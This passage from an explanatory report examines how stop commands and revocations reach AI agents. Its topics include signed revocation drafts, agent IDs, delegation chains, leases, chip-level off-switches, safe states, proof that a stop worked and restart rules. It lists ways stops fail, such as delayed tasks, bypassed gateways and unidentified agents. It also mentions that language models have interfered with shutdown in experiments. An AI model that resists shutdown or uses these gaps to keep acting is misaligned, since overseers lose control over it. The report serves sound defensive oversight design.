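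It would be safer to install a second algorithm, based on different mathematics, before anyone needs it. Galileo has something similar in its emergency alert, which receivers check with a hash tree rather than an ordinary signature. FROST would not help, because it relies on the same kind of mathematical problem as ECDSA, and a large enough quantum computer would defeat both. The authority must also be able to switch off a broken algorithm remotely. This power is dangerous, because anyone who could forge the instruction could make executors ignore every genuine stop.

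### Proposals for AI agents

None of the schemes described here for signing AI agents' permissions and revocations is a finished standard. *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, 2026) defines a short signed statement that withdraws permission for a particular action by an agent, such as a payment. Apart from Howlett's hierarchy of issuers, this is the closest of the schemes to a signed stop command.

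The receiver can check the revocation statement offline if it already holds the public key of the person revoking the permission. The statement names both the permission and a hash of the action, so nobody can use it against a different action with the same reference number. It has to pass nine checks, and it never expires. A valid statement shows only who signed it, not that the signer had the authority to revoke the permission or that everyone who needed the statement received it.

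Schrock's verifier rejects any statement that fails a single check, so a genuine revocation with a small fault could leave the agent free to act. The draft reduces this danger with a rule that a lack of fresh information must never count as proof that a permission is still valid. A receiver following this rule would check the permission's current status before letting the agent continue. Schrock also covers revocations that arrive while the agent is acting. If the revocation is recorded first, the action must not go ahead. If the action started first, the record must show that, because a late revocation cannot undo an action such as a payment.

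Schrock's draft expires on 28 January 2027 unless he renews it. Like the others below, it is an Internet-Draft, a working document that lasts at most six months and that the IETF has not adopted as a standard. Jovancevic (2026), in *SAIP*, proposed signed identities for agents, and that April version expired on 20 October. Two other drafts share a name. IETF's *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* avoids central identity providers, while IETF's *Agent Identity Protocol* (2026) relies on a registry where people can look up or revoke an agent's key. Both mainly address how to prove who an agent is and what it may do, but a stop channel also needs a way to prove who the regulator is.

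AULA is closer to a complete legal design. The events that can end an agent's permissions include a "determination of a binding authority", which could cover an order from a court or regulator. However, Blycha and colleagues have not yet produced detailed message specifications, and they list a formal threat model and tests of the system among their open questions.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an even earlier stage. In February it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes it as the outline of a proposed project on how organizations should identify and control agents that use their systems. NIST received more than 600 formal responses and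 scheduled a talk on its next steps for 10 November, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). A standard for identifying agents would help an executor find the right agent to stop, but governments would still have to decide whose keys the executor should accept.

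## How does a genuine stop reach the right agents, and what should silence mean?

An order to pause agent 4417 has no effect until somebody matches that number to a running program. A company may have started dozens of dispatch agents from the same model, and some of those may have created helper agents.

### Giving each agent an identifier

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, meaning one running copy with its own user and history, much like a single chat session. An attacker may hijack one copy while the others work normally, so a stop command needs to identify the copy as well as the model. In its simplest form, the ID has one part for the system and another for the instance. It can also link to the system's documentation, its past incidents, the agent that created the instance and any agents the instance has created.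 A regulator could then order a pause of one instance and every agent descended from it.

The 2024 paper describes how IDs might help shut down a malfunctioning agent. In its example, an agent starts spamming forums and overloading websites, and each site reports the agent's ID to the company that runs it. Several reports of the same ID help the company find the right instance. Without the ID, each site could still block the agent's access token or network address, but the agent could move on to other sites. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds that a token identifies an agent to only one service.

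A digital signature reveals altered or invented IDs, but someone could still attach a genuine ID to a different agent unless something ties the ID to the agent's own messages. If a criminal's agent used 4417's ID, the regulator might stop the wrong agent with a genuine command.

Identifiers for agents are still at an early stage. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes a draft specification that ties an agent's identity to a domain name, a certificate and a public log. The Linux Foundation adopted the project on 10 November, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026). The sample name on the project's site contains a domain and a version number, so it seems to identify a service rather than one running copy. A stop addressed to such a name might halt every running copy of the service.

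*Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) describes several other identity schemes competing for adoption. Agent identity also came up repeatedly at the IETF's recent meeting in San Francisco, according to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026). The NIST paper by Booth and colleagues raises the basic, still open question of whether an agent's identity details should be fixed or last only for a single task. If they changed with every task, a stop order sent to the ID an agent had on Monday might not reach it on Tuesday.

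### Agents without an identifier

A stop command addressed to an ID cannot reach an agent without one. People who run agents on their own machines may never request IDs for them, and the 2024 paper leaves the details of giving those agents IDs to future work. Intruders have a strong reason not to give their agents IDs. IDs would have helped Hugging Face in July 2026 only if the attacking agents had presented them.

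Other companies can refuse to deal with unidentified agents. Blycha and colleagues favour this in AULA, their agent-registration scheme. An unregistered copy would keep running, but participating banks and shops would turn it away. Chan and colleagues more cautiously recommend that services keep admitting agents without IDs, perhaps with limits on how much they can do, and that any ID requirement start with activities such as large payments and contacting people. They worry mainly about privacy, since a persistent ID could let companies and governments follow a user's agent from site to site. AULA's public register would reduce that risk by leaving out names, though the registrar would still hold them.

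A service could also give agents a separate entrance, which the 2025 paper calls an agent channel. If a harmful program were spreading between agents, the service could close that entrance without shutting out its human customers. Closing it would stop both identified and unidentified agents, including harmless ones, but only if they used the entrance meant for them.

### Ending the authority of a whole chain

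Suppose agent 4417 has given a route-planning agent permission to use the company's maps, and the route planner has passed a narrower permission to a third agent that buys traffic data. If somebody shuts down only 4417, the other two may keep working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this as a gap in managing agents' identities and recommends passing the interruption down the chain.

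Under AULA, revoking 4417's credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, so the route planner and the data buyer would lose their authority without separate orders. If a complete halt would cause serious losses, the company could narrow 4417's powers instead.

Existing standards provide part of what is needed to stop an agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a way to revoke tokens in OAuth, a widely used system for granting access to online services. Revoking one token can also end others based on the same grant, depending partly on the server's policy. If a service looks up a token every time an agent presents it, revocation can take effect at the next request. But some tokens carry all the information the service needs, so the service may keep accepting them until they expire.

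The 2013 standard also does little for an outsider, because the server accepts a revocation request only from the program that holds the token. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposed letting a security tool or outside identity provider request that all of a user's tokens be revoked at once, but the draft expired in August without becoming a standard. The OpenID Foundation (2025) has approved standards for telling other systems that a login session has ended, including sessions that belong to what it calls "human or robotic users". Cooperating companies can use these standards to notify each other, but each recipient still has to act on the notice.

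A stop command takes time to reach every agent. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulated a revocation among ten banking agents with three levels of delegation. Even the fastest method let about 15 operations through while the notice was spreading. That count depends on the delays chosen for the simulation, but some delay is unavoidable when the agents are on different machines.

A chain can also have more than one starting point. If the route planner also serves a hospital, revoking 4417's permission should not end the hospital's. *VERA* (2026) withdraws a particular link between two agents and leaves an agent active if it has another valid source of authority. This is right if only 4417 is at fault. If the route planner itself is dangerous, the regulator has to name it as the target, because revoking 4417's link would leave it working for the hospital.

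Blycha and colleagues explain that under common law, a company can still be bound by a deal its agent makes after the company revokes its authority, if the other party acted in good faith and had not heard about the revocation.

### What survives

Revoking a credential cannot recall data that an agent has already copied elsewhere. Nor does it end access through a password or token that the agent obtained separately. Tasks already under way are harder to trace, because they may be waiting on other companies' computers. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* compares several signs that people might take as proof of a stop:

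| Sign | What it establishes | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| A reply accepting the cancellation | A service accepted or attempted the request | The work itself, helper agents and messages already sent |
| The program has exited | One program ended | Remote tasks, scheduled jobs and stored credentials |
| The issuer has revoked the token | The issuer no longer honours that token | Other tokens derived from it, and work that a service has already accepted |

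All three signs can appear together while a delayed task is still waiting to run. The paper's remedy is a fence, a check at the service that would carry out the action, which rejects any request that still relies on the old authority. In a small simulated test suite, a delayed action went through in two runs that used only cancellation and in one that only withdrew the authority at its source. The fence blocked the action in the runs that added it. A fence works only at services that install one, so a payment company without one could still process an old request.

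### Why the executor should sit outside the agent

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the controls for pausing, cancelling and timing out agents in six widely used open-source toolkits. In all six, an action could still take effect after the person in charge had reason to think the agent had stopped. With live AI models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. The failure did not normally appear in more realistic tasks, so the figure is a poor estimate of everyday risk, but a stop command has to work in unusual conditions too.

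Khan's solution is a separate program that must approve every action before it affects the outside world. The program blocked every failure Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. The protection works only if the agent cannot bypass it.

Theory also gives a reason to keep the switch out of the agent's reach. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a person who can switch off a robot and a robot that can disable the switch. If the robot is certain that its goal is right, it gains by disabling the switch unless the person is perfectly rational, because the person might shut it down by mistake. If it is uncertain what the person wants, it has a reason to leave the switch alone, because it can learn from the person's decision. In some experiments, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

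The executor can be a service that receives the agent's requests or a device that the agent cannot alter. For example, Blycha and colleagues report NVIDIA's claim that its Sentry design can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent within milliseconds. Credentials need similar protection. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping agents' keys in hardware, because many agents now hold secrets that they can copy out.

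### Stopping on command or running on a lease

Silence leaves an agent running if it waits for a stop command, but halts an agent that runs on a lease.

| | Stop on command | Lease |
|---|---|---|
| If no message arrives | The agent keeps running | The agent stops |
| If an attacker blocks messages | Missed stop | False stop |
| If an attacker forges a message | False stop | Missed stop |
| Longest wait for a genuine stop | No limit, because the command may never arrive | The time left on the permission |

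A lease is a good way to stop an agent that has lost contact or moved to an unknown machine, provided something outside the agent enforces the expiry. But it also makes the renewal service an attractive target, since an attacker who takes it offline can stop every agent without stealing a key.

Permissions that expire sooner stop agents faster but make them more vulnerable to outages of the renewal service. With 60-minute permissions, an agent that renewed just before the regulator withdrew its authority could run for up to another hour, making 1,200 payments at the earlier example's rate of 20 a minute. Five-minute permissions would limit this to at most five minutes and 100 payments, but an outage of the renewal service lasting longer than five minutes would stop every agent.

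Shorter outages can stop agents too. If agents renew only when their permissions run out, and those times are evenly spread, then for an outage no longer than the permission:

*share of agents stopped = length of outage ÷ length of permission*

A three-minute outage would stop 60% of agents with five-minute permissions and 5% of those with 60-minute permissions. Renewing early prevents most of these stops. If every agent renewed its five-minute permission each minute, it would always have at least four minutes left, so a three-minute outage would stop none of them. An agent whose permission was withdrawn would still stop within five minutes. Renewing more often increases traffic, and a million agents would send almost 17,000 renewal requests a second.

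On the agent's side, *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026), a design for supercomputers, counts each lease from when the machine sent its renewal request and subtracts a safety margin, so a slow reply cannot extend the lease. It also sets a minimum lease length so that a working machine never loses its lease between renewals.

Permission times can add up along a chain of helpers. If 4417 renews its helper's five-minute permission just before its own runs out, the helper could keep running for up to ten minutes after the withdrawal, and the helper's helper for up to 15. Designers can prevent this by never letting a permission outlast the one it came from. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a related scheme in which helpers need regular proof that their parent is still running, which limits how long they can continue after it stops.

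The right response to silence depends on what the agent does, as it does for rockets that lose their command signal. An agent that moves money should probably stop, while one that watches hospital patients might do more harm by stopping than by continuing. An agent could also hold several leases of different lengths. Agent 4417 might need a new permission every five minutes to accept deliveries and every hour to guide robots already on the street. A brief outage would then halt new deliveries without stranding any robots.

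### A lease built into the chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed building a lease into the chips that run AI models. The design is for stolen or diverted chips, where the authorities may not know the location and the owner may have cut the internet connection. An off command could not reliably reach such a chip, but the chip could stop by itself when its lease ran out.

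Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling a simple but essential operation, and each block would work as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so its part of the chip does nothing.
2. The block generates a fresh random number and sends it to an authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authorizer signs a licence that is valid only for that number. An old licence therefore won't work again.
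4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops its part of the chip when none remains.

A block would need about 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. The main protection is the number of blocks, because anyone trying to use the chip without a licence would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits they control.

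A thief who obtained the authorizer's private key could issue unlimited licences, which would defeat the off-switch. If somebody destroyed every copy of the key, all the chips that depended on it would stop for good. Petrie suggests backups in several places, shared control of the key and different keys for different batches of chips. The last precaution is particularly important because the public key is part of the circuit, so the authorizer could not send the chips a replacement.

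Licences would last long enough to restore contact after a network outage, perhaps several days. In an emergency, staff could send them by satellite or carry them on storage devices. Waiting days for a licence to expire is much too slow for an agent that is emptying bank accounts. Expiry would also stop everything on the chip, including other customers' work, although Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular models or tasks.

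The proposal is still only a design. It would need the support of the leading chip designers, and new hardware usually takes years to develop and longer to replace older chips. An earlier version proposed by Petrie, which relies on chips' existing security features, would be quicker to introduce but easier for someone with physical access to the chip to defeat.

### Stopping in the middle of a task

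The EU AI Act's stop button must bring a system to a "safe state", but Perez notes that such rules rarely specify what counts as one. For an agent with many jobs in progress, the answer may differ from job to job. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* distinguishes four stages of a task, which would call for different responses from 4417:

| Stage | Example | Sensible response to a pause |
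|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A delivery not yet assigned to a robot | Drop it |
| Accepted | A charging slot booked with another company | Cancel it and wait for confirmation |
| Under way | A robot carrying medicine across a street | Get the robot to the kerb and tell a person about the medicine |
| Finishing | A refund the bank is processing | Find out whether it went through, and don't send it again |

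The company should prepare these responses before the agent is deployed, since there will be little time to work them out in an emergency. They also need a time limit, because an operator that didn't want to stop could otherwise keep finding unfinished work to do before it "reached a safe state".

When an agent stops, another agent or a person may have to take over its unfinished tasks. *HearthNet* (2026), a system of agents for smart homes, sorts a failed agent's tasks into confirmed, in progress and blocked. It gives a task in progress to another agent only if that agent is able to do it and receives a new lease. Otherwise the task waits or goes to a person. This is safer than having the replacement guess what the first agent intended.

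### Confirming that the stop worked

An agent's silence is ambiguous, like silence from its controllers. The agent may have stopped, or it may still be running with a broken connection. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) proposes a way for agents to report their condition to a server. The server marks an agent "unreachable" if it receives nothing for two and a half times the usual reporting interval, which is 150 seconds for an agent that reports every minute. When the agent reports again, the server restores its status automatically. This is convenient for monitoring, but a stopped agent's return should raise an alarm.

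Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The sending system queues the message.
3. The receiving system acknowledges it.
4. The receiving system checks and stores it.
5. Every gateway, meaning each checkpoint between the agent and its tools, starts enforcing it.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a set period.

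They tested the gap between the fourth and fifth stages on 16 cloud machines. Two receivers each passed revocations to four gateways. The researchers cut one receiver's link to its gateways, but it still stored and acknowledged the message, so the sender saw nothing wrong. Of 225 calls that the revocation should have blocked, 112 took effect. None did when the link worked. The disconnected gateways handled exactly those 112 calls, so the proportion reflects the set-up and does not predict how often real revocations fail. The test does show that a sender can receive an acknowledgement while half the gateways still allow revoked calls.

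A second test used a live agent that could choose its next step after each result. When the revocation worked, the gateways refused all 31 later calls. When the link was broken, the agent made 344 further calls, 145 of which changed files or databases.

A regulator should therefore ask for evidence from the services the agent acts on as well as from the company and the agent. For 4417, that might mean asking the payment provider and checking the robots' logs. Liu and colleagues' method covers only the gateways on its list and a limited period, so it would miss an unrecorded access route. When evidence is missing, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* reports the result as "indeterminate" rather than assuming success after a wait. A regulator could do the same and extend the stop to the next level, such as the cloud company, until it had an answer.

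### Who may restart the agent?

None of the forty instruments Perez surveyed fully explains what a company must preserve after a stop or when the system may resume, so there was no statute to follow when Anthropic's models returned in stages in June 2026.

For an external stop, the issuer should normally approve the restart, and a court should be able to overrule it. If the operator could restart 4417 alone, the stop would be only a request. But the operator should supply the evidence, because it knows most about the fault. The regulator would want to know what caused the problem, what the company changed, how the agent behaved in a supervised test, and which tasks and credentials from before the stop still exist. If the agent could hurt people, someone outside the company should check the answers.

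A forged restart would undo a genuine stop, so executors should check restart orders at least as carefully as stop commands. Lifting a pause might also need more signatures than ordering one. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for agents, allows only an authorized party to change a credential's status, and that party must record the reason and time. It also treats restoring a suspended credential and issuing a new one as different operations.

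A new credential is usually safer after a serious incident, because somebody may have copied the old one. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a program for running agents in isolation, issues new credentials at each restart and invalidates the old ones, according to Blycha and colleagues. *HearthNet* also makes a restarted agent fetch the current state of the home before it can act, and rejects commands based on old information.

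Restarting an agent can also cause harm. Khan found that one toolkit repeated actions from before a pause when the agent resumed. If agent 4417 had sent a refund just before the regulator paused it, restarting it without checking could send the refund again. The company should first compare the agent's list of unfinished work with the bank's records, then let it resume with a few robots before giving it back the whole fleet.
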